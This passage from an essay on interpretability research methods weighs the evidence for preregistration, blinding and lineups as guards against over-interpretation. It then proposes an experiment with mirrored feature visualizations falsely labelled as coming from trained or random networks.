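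The evidence that preregistration reduces bias is mostly correlational. Vaccaro cites studies that found smaller effects and more null results in preregistered research. Reduced bias would explain this, but researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways or test less likely hypotheses.

Randomized networks, harder test images and placebo explanations have already changed what interpretability researchers conclude, although the placebo studies with human readers were small or imperfect.

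The case for the other safeguards rests mainly on analogy. Lineups have a clear mathematical justification, but that doesn't tell us how much they would improve researchers' judgements of heatmaps or features. We also don't know how much it would help to have people interpret neural networks independently, or to hide the proposed label from them. These precautions are sensible and take little effort, but no study seems to have measured how much they reduce over-interpretation.

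Researchers could test whether blinding is needed by adapting the pig experiment. They would show interpretability researchers the same feature visualization twice, mirrored the second time, and say that one copy came from a trained network and the other from a random one. Half of the participants would see the labels swapped. If people described more meaningful content in whichever copy they thought came from the trained network, the difference would directly measure how much their expectations had added.
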